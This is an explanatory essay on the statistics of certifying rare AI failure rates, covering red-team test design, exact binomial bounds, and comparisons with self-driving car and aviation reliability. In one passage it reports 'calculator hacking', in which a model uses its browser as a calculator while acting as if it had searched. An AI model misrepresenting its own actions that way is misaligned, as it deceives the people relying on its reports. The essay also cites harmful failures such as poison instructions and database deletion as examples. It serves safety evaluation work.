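# Combining absolute and relative error margins when certifying rare AI failure rates

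## Failure rates and two ways to measure error

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that one use of it ends in a particular kind of failure, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a poison or a software agent deleting a customer's database. Developers measure such rates before release by running the system many times and counting the failures. This works for common failures, but for rare ones the count is often zero. The same system may still fail thousands of times after release, because people use it far more often than anyone can test it. The usual way of stating a margin of error also works poorly for rare failures. A gap of 0.01 percentage points between the estimate and the true rate hardly matters for a failure that happens one time in ten, but it makes the estimate useless for one that happens one time in a million.

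### What the rate refers to

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a research agenda from a nonprofit group, puts the definition in symbols. Draw an input x at random from a distribution D of inputs, let the model M respond, and pass the response to a detector C, which outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

p = P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

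The detector, or "judge", can be a person, a program or another model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a failure on the first attempt and a harmless answer on the second. The failure rate is therefore a probability over both the inputs and the model's random choices. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, hold the prompt fixed and study only the model's randomness, which gives a different number from a rate averaged over all users.

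For the same model, p changes with the judge and the distribution. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge, which also flags borderline answers, produces a higher rate. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat the users of a language model as a fleet, nearly all of them benign, with a small adversarial share, and ask how often a safety violation occurs for a given share. Suppose attackers succeed on one try in a hundred and nobody else triggers the failure. The failure rate is then one in a million if attackers send one query in ten thousand, and one in ten thousand if they send one query in a hundred.

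Testers must also decide what counts as one use. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic chatbot. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. On four of the prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal, but the card does not give the total number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, but not how often a single response, which is what a user receives, was harmful.

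### Small rates at large volume

Let N be the deployment volume, the number of uses expected after release. The expected number of failures is N times p, even if failures come in clusters. If the uses are independent, all N of them pass without failure with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million and N is a billion, the expected number of failures is 1,000. The chance of no failures is about e^−1000, so at least one is practically certain. Even a deployment of a million uses has a 63% chance of at least one failure, and three million uses raise that to 95%. In a test of 10,000 uses, the expected number of failures is only 0.01, so the same system has about a 99% chance of showing none, despite an expected 1,000 failures over a billion uses.

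A billion uses is a small number for a popular chatbot. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, people sent OpenAI's ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had roughly 700 million weekly users. At that rate, people send a billion messages in less than ten hours, and a failure rate of one in a million per message would cause 2,500 failures a day. ChatGPT has since passed 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* in December 2026. Yang and colleagues worry even about one-in-a-billion failures, since a billion people running agents continuously would encounter them repeatedly.

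### Absolute and relative error

The absolute error of an estimate is its distance from the true failure rate. The relative error is that distance divided by the true rate. Suppose an estimate is too high by 0.0001. If the true rate is 10%, the estimate is 10.01%, the relative error is 0.1%, and nobody would act differently if they knew the true rate. If the true rate is one in a million, the estimate is 101 in a million. The relative error is 100, or 10,000%, and someone planning for a billion uses would expect 101,000 failures instead of 1,000.

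The forecast is wrong by the same 100,000 failures in both cases, but that error is negligible compared with the 100 million failures that a 10% rate produces. The absolute error measures the size of the mistake in failures, and the relative error measures how large that mistake is compared with the true number. For tiny rates, researchers in rare-event simulation mostly insist on relative error. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives the usual reason, that an estimate of a tiny quantity is meaningful only if its error is small compared with that quantity. McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, show the problem with using the same absolute margin for every rate. A margin of 0.0004 around a true rate of one in a million gives an interval from zero to 0.000401, whose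 upper end is about 400 times the rate. Around a true rate of 10%, the same margin is tighter than most studies need and requires a great many samples. McGrath and Burke recommend a relative margin of between 10% and 50%.

Another weakness of an absolute margin is that a tester can meet it without running any tests when the true failure rate is low. If the tester reports a failure rate of zero for every system, the report satisfies an absolute margin of 0.0001 for any system whose true rate is below 0.0001, even though its relative error is always 100%.

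Relative error also treats underestimates and overestimates differently. An underestimate can never be off by more than 100%, since a rate cannot fall below zero, while an overestimate can be off by any amount. Some researchers therefore prefer to state errors as factors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), divides the larger of the forecast and realized rates by the smaller. Its worst miss for the model GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2. The absolute error is about 0.03 percentage points and the relative error is 95%, but only the factor, 21, shows how bad the forecast was.

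Relative error can also be too strict. If a failure is a minor nuisance and any rate below one in ten thousand is acceptable, mistaking a rate of one in a billion for one in a hundred million is a tenfold error but does no harm. A combined margin can tolerate such errors because it accepts an estimate that meets either an absolute limit or a relative one.

### How precise a count of failures can be

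How large an error should a tester expect from plain counting? Score each of n independent test uses as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The average of one such score is p. Because squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged, the average of the squared score is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent trials add up, so the number of failures has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n gives the estimated rate and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, the typical size of the miss, is the square root of that. Dividing it by p gives the relative standard error:

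√(p(1 − p)/n) ÷ p = √((1 − p)/(np)).

When p is small, 1 − p is nearly 1, and the expression is approximately 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures in the test, relative precision depends almost entirely on that number. A hundred expected failures give a relative standard error of 10%, and four hundred give 5%. If only one failure is expected, a million trials give about the same relative precision as a hundred.

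For a test of 10,000 uses the figures are:

| True failure rate | Expected failures | Standard error | Relative standard error | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.003 | 3% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.001 | 10% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0003 | 32% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 | 100% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.00003 | 316% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,000% | 99% |

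From the top row to the bottom, the standard error falls by a factor of 300 while the relative standard error rises by a slightly larger factor. A developer who reports only the absolute standard error will seem to measure rare failures more precisely than common ones.

The 1,000% in the bottom row needs some care, because no single test is likely to miss by that amount. In 99 tests out of 100 the tester sees no failure and gets a zero estimate, which is 100% too low. In nearly all the rest the tester sees one failure and gets one in ten thousand, a hundred times too high. A count out of 10,000 cannot produce any value in between, so every possible result is badly wrong in relative terms. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), a paper on simulating rare failures of safety-critical systems, states the general fact: as the expected number of failures in the test goes to zero, the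 chance of missing a given relative margin goes to one. (The margin has to be below 100%, or a zero estimate would meet it.)

Reducing the relative error takes more samples, and the number needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to 1/p. Wang and colleagues estimate that a 10% relative error requires about 100/p samples, or 10 million for a rate of one in 100,000. By the same rule, a rate of one in a billion requires 100 billion. Both figures treat the 10% margin as one standard error. A tester who wants to be within 10% at 95% confidence needs nearly four times as many samples, and McGrath and Burke list 38 million for the rate of one in 100,000.

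### What a confidence level means

A confidence level describes how a method performs over many repetitions. If a tester repeats a whole test many times on the same system using a 95% method, the resulting intervals will contain the true failure rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. This does not mean that any one published interval has a 95% chance of being right. The confidence level also accounts only for random sampling error. A judge who overlooks half of the failures will halve the estimated rate, whatever the confidence level.

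Some popular methods also fall short of their stated confidence level when failures are rare. The textbook 95% interval is the estimated rate plus or minus about two standard errors, computed from that same estimate. McGrath and Burke calculated that, in a test of about 600 trials, this interval contains a true rate of 0.1% only 45% of the time. More than half of such tests produce no failures, which makes the estimated standard error zero and reduces the interval to the single value zero. Exact binomial methods avoid this.

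### Estimating, bounding and deciding

If a developer runs 10,000 independent uses and sees no failure, what the developer can claim depends on the test's purpose.

The result gives an estimated failure rate of zero, and the table shows how little that means. A good estimate is neither far above nor far below the true rate, and getting one requires the tester to see failures, preferably dozens.

Bounding the rate from above is easier. An upper confidence bound comes from a method whose result is at or above the true rate in at least a stated share of repeated tests. A test with no failures is enough to compute one, and here it is about three in ten thousand at 95% confidence. If the true rate is one in a million, this bound is still valid, even though it is 300 times the true rate.

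To decide whether the failure rate is below a limit, the developer compares the upper bound with the limit. If the limit is one in a thousand, the bound is below it, and a better estimate would not change the result, whether the true rate is one in ten thousand or one in a billion. If the limit is one in 100,000, the bound is above it, so the same test can't show whether the rate is below the limit. Comparing the estimate with the limit would be a mistake, because a test with no failures gives an estimate of zero, which is below every limit.

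How much evidence a decision needs depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and who begins with even odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, the regulator needs 915 trials without a failure before choosing the lower one. If it is 0.01%, the regulator needs 92,097. Comparing two models also takes many trials. Kaur calculates that a system with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, but a test with an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved that rate takes about 3,679 prompts for each model.

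### Why red-team prompts are not a sample of uses

This arithmetic assumes that the test uses are drawn at random from the distribution that matters. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its failures, choose prompts that they expect to cause failures. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team as its own distribution, which makes its success rate a valid failure rate, though not the one that users will experience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes such a warning about its tests on difficult prompts: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

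Kaur shows that a red team's failure rate can be too low, making a model look safer than it is. If the failures occur on inputs that users send constantly but the red team almost never tries, the red team may find no failures even when the failure rate in use is close to 100%. The practical record is mixed at best. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one OpenAI model to the next. Difficult prompts, picked because earlier models had failed on them, predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance. On the same categories, a uniform sample of real conversations, with the new model writing the next reply, predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time.

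Red-teaming is better than uniform sampling at finding very rare failures. Williams and colleagues concede that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million; the chance is about 10%. They want developers to keep stress-testing for such failures, even though finding one does not show how often it happens.

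## A red-team test with few or no failures

A red team draws 10,000 prompts independently from a stated distribution, runs each one once and finds no failures. How high could the failure rate still be? To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that users' prompts will come from the same distribution and that the judge catches every failure.

### Deriving the bound

At a failure rate of p, all n prompts pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean test. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean test has a chance of exactly 5%:

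(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 10,000 this gives an upper bound of 0.02995%. The bound is wrong only if the true failure rate is higher, and in that case fewer than one in twenty such tests would have no failures.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives np ≈ 2.996, or p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Here it gives 0.03%, slightly above the exact figure. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* presents a formula that works at any confidence level. The approximate bound is 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%, so certifying the same bound at 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many clean trials as at 95%.

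Drug researchers have used the rule of three for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes how it can make a side effect look more common than it is. Regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule to classify the frequency of some side effects that come to light only after a drug goes on sale. This treats an upper bound as an estimate. If none of 300 trial patients had the side effect, the rule gives 1 in 100, even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

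When a trial finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The formula accounts only for the number of patients. Likewise, it doesn't account for failures that a red team's judge overlooks.

### What the bound leaves open

A failure rate of 0.03% means 300,000 failures over a billion uses. That isn't a forecast, because a system that will fail a thousand times, or never, would also be expected to pass the test with no failures.

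Kaur measures how much a test with no failures should change anyone's mind by comparing its probability under two candidate failure rates. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean test of 10,000 trials is about 150 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If they are one in a million and one in two million, the same result is only 1.005 times as likely under the lower rate, so a regulator who began with even odds would end up giving the lower rate a probability of about 50.1%. A single failure would be much stronger evidence, because it is about twice as likely under the higher rate.

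Certifying a failure rate below one in a million takes 2,995,731 trials without a failure, about 300 times the size of the original test. Solving the equation for n gives this number as ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.000001).

A system that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in two million, it will produce 1.5 failures on average and has a 22% chance of producing none. To have a 95% chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about one in 58 million, far below the limit.

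### When a few failures turn up

The same reasoning works for any number of failures. Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934, and *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) describes it alongside alternatives. If the test produces x failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of x or fewer failures is exactly 5%. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit uses 2.5% instead of 5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of x or more failures is 2.5%. Even when the test produces no failures, the two-sided upper limit is higher, at 3.7/n, or 0.037%, compared with 0.030% for the one-sided limit. A developer who publishes a "95% upper limit" should say whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

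When p is small, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution very closely, and only the expected count, λ = np, matters. The chance of no failure is e^−λ and the chance of exactly one is λe^−λ. After one failure the upper limit therefore solves e^−λ(1 + λ) = 0.05, which gives λ = 4.74. Dividing by n turns the limit into a bound on the rate. For a test of 10,000 the one-sided 95% limits are:

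| Failures seen | Upper limit on expected count | Estimated rate | Upper bound on rate | Gap in percentage points | Gap relative to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.030% | 0.030 | undefined |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.01% | 0.047% | 0.037 | 374% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.02% | 0.063% | 0.043 | 215% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.05% | 0.105% | 0.055 | 110% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 0.10% | 0.170% | 0.070 | 70% |

As the number of failures rises, the absolute gap between the estimate and the bound more than doubles, while the relative gap, which is undefined at zero failures, falls to 70%. The test with no failures therefore looks like the most precise of the five in absolute terms, but it is the least informative about the size of the true rate.

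The second column, read in millions, also gives the number of trials needed to certify a rate of one in a million: 3 million with no failures, 4.74 million with one, and 17 million with ten. Allowing failures requires more trials but makes a good system more likely to pass. With 17 million trials and up to ten failures allowed, a system has a 95% chance of passing if its true rate is about one in 2.7 million. To have the same chance in the test that allows no failures, it would need a rate of one in 58 million. The developer has to fix the number of trials and the number of allowed failures in advance. Extending a failed test until the count looks acceptable gives the system more than one chance to pass, so the 5% limit on the chance of wrongly certifying it no longer holds.

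The Clopper-Pearson method never falls short of its stated confidence level, whatever the true rate. But Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative", because its 95% intervals often contain the true rate much more than 95% of the time and are wider than they need to be. I think that fault is tolerable for a safety claim, since it errs toward caution.

### Why the textbook interval collapses

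Statisticians call the textbook interval the Wald interval. At 95% confidence its formula is:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the share of trials that failed.

The Wald interval has zero width after a test with no failures because its formula estimates sampling variability from the observed failure rate, and an observed rate of zero gives an estimate of zero. With one failure in 10,000, the interval runs from −0.010% to 0.030%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is below the 0.037% that the exact two-sided method gives after no failures. If the true rate is one in a million, the nominal 95% interval contains it only when the test produces a failure, which happens in about one test in a hundred.

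Running more trials does not reliably make the Wald interval more likely to contain the true failure rate. Brown and colleagues calculated that, for a true rate of 0.5%, the probability rises to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one failure. Their interval has an upper limit of about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592. From 592 trials on, the interval from any such test excludes the true rate, and about 15% of tests with 592 trials have exactly one failure.

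The formula is nevertheless common in AI testing. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small language-model tests with known true accuracy. On tests with 100 questions, the formula's nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often on smaller tests. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

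The Bayesian option suits the simulated accuracy scores, which were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, but it is a poor choice for rare failures. After 10,000 clean trials, the central 95% of the Bayesian distribution runs from about 2.5 to 369 in a million. It excludes a true rate of one in a million, even though a clean test is the most likely result at that rate, because it cuts off the lowest 2.5% of the distribution. A one-sided Bayesian upper bound from the same prior is almost identical to the rule of three.

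### How the Wilson interval behaves

Wilson's 1927 method avoids the collapse by computing the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. A candidate p belongs in the interval if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. After a test with no failures, this condition is p ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), which simplifies to p ≤ 3.84/(n + 3.84). For 10,000 trials, the interval runs from zero to 0.038%, close to the exact two-sided result.

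Brown and colleagues show that the interval's coverage, the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true rate, can fall to 83.8% when the true rate is very low, near 0.1765/n. In a test of 10,000, that is about one in 57,000. A system with that rate has an 83.8% chance of producing no failures, and the interval then contains the true rate. But a single failure raises the interval's lower end just above the true rate. These misses make the system look worse than it is, which matters to someone estimating the rate but much less to someone trying to prevent an unsafe release.

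A one-sided Wilson bound can understate the failure rate. Replacing 1.96 with 1.645, the usual figure for a one-sided 95% bound, gives 0.027% after a clean test, below the exact bound of 0.030%. If the true rate is just above 0.027%, about 6.7% of tests come out clean and give a bound that is too low, which is more than the 5% a 95% bound allows. The gap is small, but the exact formula is no harder to use.

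### Judging intervals by relative margin

An interval can have high coverage just by being uselessly wide, so McGrath and Burke judged four methods by both coverage and relative margin of error. The methods were Wald, Clopper-Pearson, Wilson and Agresti-Coull, a variant of Wald that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to the data. For true rates from 10% down to one in a million, they calculated each method's coverage and its relative margin, which is the interval's average half-width divided by the true rate. Their target is coverage within one percentage point of the stated level and a relative margin of at most 50%. They consider a relative margin above 100% unacceptable.

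By this standard, the methods differ less than their reputations suggest. Wald's worst coverage occurs in small tests, where all four intervals are too wide to be useful. At a true rate of one in a million, all four first meet the target together at about 17 million trials. Coverage jumps up and down as the test grows, so staying within the target at every larger size takes more trials: 29 million for Wilson, 47 million for Agresti-Coull, 74 million for Wald and 100 million for Clopper-Pearson. McGrath and Burke count coverage above 96% as a miss, just like coverage below 94%, so their figure for Clopper-Pearson reflects a penalty for being too cautious. A regulator who wants a guaranteed upper bound has no reason to apply that penalty.

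McGrath and Burke's recommended margin of 10% to 50% is a compromise: below that range the samples become very large, and above it the intervals are too vague and their coverage deteriorates. For a Wald interval, the required test size is

n = 1.96²(1 − p*)/(r²p*),

where r is the relative margin and p* is the tester's advance guess at the failure rate. A 40% margin at one in a million takes 24 million trials. The guess is the difficulty, because a tester who guesses ten times too high runs a test ten times too small. Sampling until a set number of failures turns up is one way around this. For the test of 10,000, the 50% target is within reach only if the true rate is about 0.16% or more, enough to produce some 16 failures.

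McGrath and Burke applied the standard to three published data sets:

| Data | Estimated rate | Absolute margin | Relative margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulant use among Australian children with ADHD symptoms | 13.7% | 0.8 percentage points | 6% |
| COVID-19 cases after a second vaccine dose, 8 in 21,720 people | 0.037% | 0.025 percentage points | 69% |
| Commercial jet accidents in 2021, 23 in 21.6 million departures | 1.1 in a million | 0.00004 percentage points | 40% |

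The ADHD survey has by far the largest absolute margin and the smallest relative one. McGrath and Burke conclude that it included more children than necessary, and that about 150 would have given a 40% margin. But their calculation uses all 6,310 children in the survey, and the 13.7% refers only to those with ADHD symptoms, so the real margin must be wider than 6%.

They find the vaccine interval too wide, and calculate that at a true rate of 0.037% the Wald method would have only 89.2% coverage in a trial of that size. This is a fair criticism of the interval as an estimate of how often vaccinated people fell ill, but not of the trial, whose purpose was to compare them with people who received a placebo. The jet data pass even though their rate is about 340 times lower than the vaccine trial's, because 23 accidents give more relative precision than eight infections.

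### Prompts built from templates

All of these calculations require independent trials, but red teams often write a few templates and generate many variants of each. If a model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little evidence about the failure rate.

The usual correction is the design effect. Let m be the number of prompts per template, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template, from 0 for independent outcomes to 1 for identical ones. The m outcomes contribute m separate variances, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ times as much again. The variance is therefore larger than under independence by a factor of

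1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 10,000 prompts come from 400 templates with 25 variants each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the test is as precise as one with about 2,940 independent prompts. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.10% instead of 0.03%, or up to a million failures in a billion uses instead of 300,000.

Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, since the design effect corrects a variance, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. The beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate, is a better method. With the same correlation, it gives a bound of about 0.06%. If all variants of a template share one outcome, the red team has effectively run 400 independent trials, and the bound is 0.75%.

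A test with no failures cannot show which of these figures is right, because estimating ρ requires variation in the outcomes. The clustered standard error, which Bowyer and colleagues describe as the common remedy for related questions, is also zero in this case. The tester has to use an estimate of ρ from an earlier model that did fail, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count each template as a single trial.

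Kaur has some evidence that public test sets are repetitive. Prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble a sample of 9,089 real user queries. Similar wording makes it hard to assume that the outcomes are independent, though it doesn't prove that they are correlated.

### Repeated samples and long conversations

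The 10,000 trials might also consist of 2,000 prompts with five responses each. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the failure when the model answers it afresh. How much the extra responses add depends on how this probability varies between prompts. If it is the same for every prompt, five responses to one prompt count as five trials. If each prompt either always or never causes the failure, they count as one.

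We can get a valid bound without knowing the correlation by counting a prompt as failed if any of its five responses fails. With no failures among 2,000 prompts, the bound on the rate of failed prompts is 0.15%. A single response is no more likely to fail than at least one of the five, so 0.15% is also a valid bound for single responses. Running 10,000 different prompts once each, also with no failures, would have given a bound five times lower for the same number of responses.

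Adaptive attacks reduce the number of trials further. In Kaur's analysis, an expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. If the 10,000 prompts came from 100 such campaigns and none succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3% per campaign.

### What published results certify

Kaur's 2026 analysis applies the exact bound to public benchmarks. If a model has no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the bound certifies a failure rate below 0.57%, or one in 174. With no failures on 2,100 prompts, the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined, the certified rate is below 0.14%, or one in 701. Over a billion uses, those bounds would allow 5.7 million and 1.4 million failures. Both bounds assume that the prompts are drawn independently from the distribution of real use.

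The Claude 2 model card reports four flagged prompts out of 328, which gives an exact two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts flagged. Each prompt had five responses, so between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, and the observed rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card also reports that one prompt disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which suggests that responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated.

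Developers rarely publish such details. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about advanced AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials behind a harm rate. None of the disclosures gave enough information to work out how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur wants developers to publish the number of failures, the number of trials, what counts as a trial, the number of responses per prompt, and an estimate or upper limit for the correlation between trials. With those figures, an outsider can calculate the bound and check whether it supports the developer's claim.

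## Self-driving cars and the miles needed to show a low death rate

For a self-driving car, each mile can be treated as a trial and a death as a failure. The death rate for human drivers is already low. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. Google's test fleet had then covered about 1.3 million miles, over which we would expect 0.014 deaths at the human rate.

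### What a bound and an estimate cost

To show at 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than the human one, testers can use the exact formula behind the rule of three, with each mile as a trial and no deaths allowed:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

Estimating the rate takes much longer. Since relative precision depends on the number of failures, a 20% margin at 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths take

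n = 96.04 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 8.8 billion miles.

Both results match Kalra and Paddock's report. They calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to establish the bound and 400 years to make the estimate.

The estimate takes 32 times as many miles because it needs about 96 deaths, while the bound needs an allowance of three. Testers who want the bound drive far enough that a car at the human rate would cause three deaths on average, and then must see none. The ratio is the same for more common outcomes:

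| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles for the bound, with no failures | Miles for an estimate within 20% | Size of the 20% margin per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 0.22 |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 15 |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 38 |

A looser margin narrows the gap. An estimate within 50% needs about 15 deaths, or five times the mileage of the bound.

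The number of miles needed to show that a car's death rate is below a limit depends on the limit, not on the car's true rate. Estimating the rate within 20% takes more miles for a safer car, and a car ten times safer than human drivers would need 88 billion. The test against the limit would still be 275 million miles long, and that car would have a 74% chance of completing it without a death, compared with 5% for a car that only equals human drivers.

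Kalra and Paddock also calculate how many miles it takes to show that a car is slightly safer than human drivers. An 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles, and the same chance of detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion. These figures use a normal approximation that Kalra and Paddock reserve for more than 30 failures, so it does not suit much safer cars, which cause few deaths. With the exact method, a car ten times safer than human drivers has a 92% chance of passing a test of only 435 million miles that allows one death.

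### The earlier argument about software

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. Civil aircraft are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this requirement is not excessive, because 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But showing with 95% confidence that the requirement is met takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

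Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

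Developers usually repair software as they test it, so they could try to predict the final failure rate from the improvement so far instead of measuring it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program. Its failure probability per input was 98% after programmers removed the first bug and 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

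They found an exception for software that acts rarely in use but runs quickly in a test. If a program handles one input a day in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. The number of trials testers can run is the limit, and a chatbot developer can run far more than an aircraft maker.

### Even odds after a clean record

Littlewood and Strigini also ask how likely a system is to keep working after a test without failures. This requires a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate that describes what the tester believes before the test. Suppose the tester considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Averaging (1 − p)^n over those rates gives a probability of 1/(n + 1) that n trials all succeed, and the probability for 2n trials is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that another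 n trials succeed once n have done so:

(n + 1)/(2n + 1) ≈ 1/2.

Littlewood and Strigini obtain the same result for a system that runs continuously. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A 50% chance of surviving another billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, and a 95% chance requires 19 billion.

By this formula, a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death would have an even chance of driving another 275 million without one. Its chance of driving 3 trillion miles without a death, roughly the distance Americans drive in a year, would be about one in 11,000. No one expects a fleet to meet that standard, but the figure shows that a test without deaths gives little assurance about a much larger deployment.

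The even odds depend on the uniform prior, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is unrealistic. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that gives more weight to rates near zero, raises the chance of surviving another n trials to about 71%. A more favorable prior can raise it further, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In their example, a tester wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours after testing it for only a thousand. One prior that produces those odds already gives the system a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

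### How prior evidence can shorten the test

Engineers do usually know something about a system before they test it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a group that includes Strigini, argue that such knowledge can reduce the miles a car has to drive. They also argue that a complete prior would force the assessor to invent details that no evidence supports. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for just two statements:

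- The assessor has confidence θ that the car's death rate is at or below an engineering goal ε.
- The rate cannot be below some floor, because even a car with perfect software can suffer a burst tire.

Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. When the car has caused no deaths, this prior puts probability θ on a car exactly at the goal and the rest on a car just above the limit p. A car far above the limit would be easier to catch. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence that the rate is within the limit after n miles without a death:

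θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

In their main example, p is the human death rate and ε is a hundred times lower. Zhao and colleagues find that an assessor who starts 90% confident in the goal reaches 95% confidence in the limit after 69 million death-free miles. Starting at 10% takes 476 million. The table adds two other starting points and the effect of one death, calculated from their theorem with their floor of 10^−15 deaths per mile:

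| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 95% | 0 | 1.49 billion |
| Ordinary confidence bound, no prior | 275 million | 435 million |

This test needs fewer miles because most of the confidence comes from the prior. Going from 90% to 95% confidence means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so the 69 million miles only have to roughly double the odds, while the 275-million-mile test raises them about twentyfold. An assessor who starts 95% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers has already reached the 95% target and does not need to test it.

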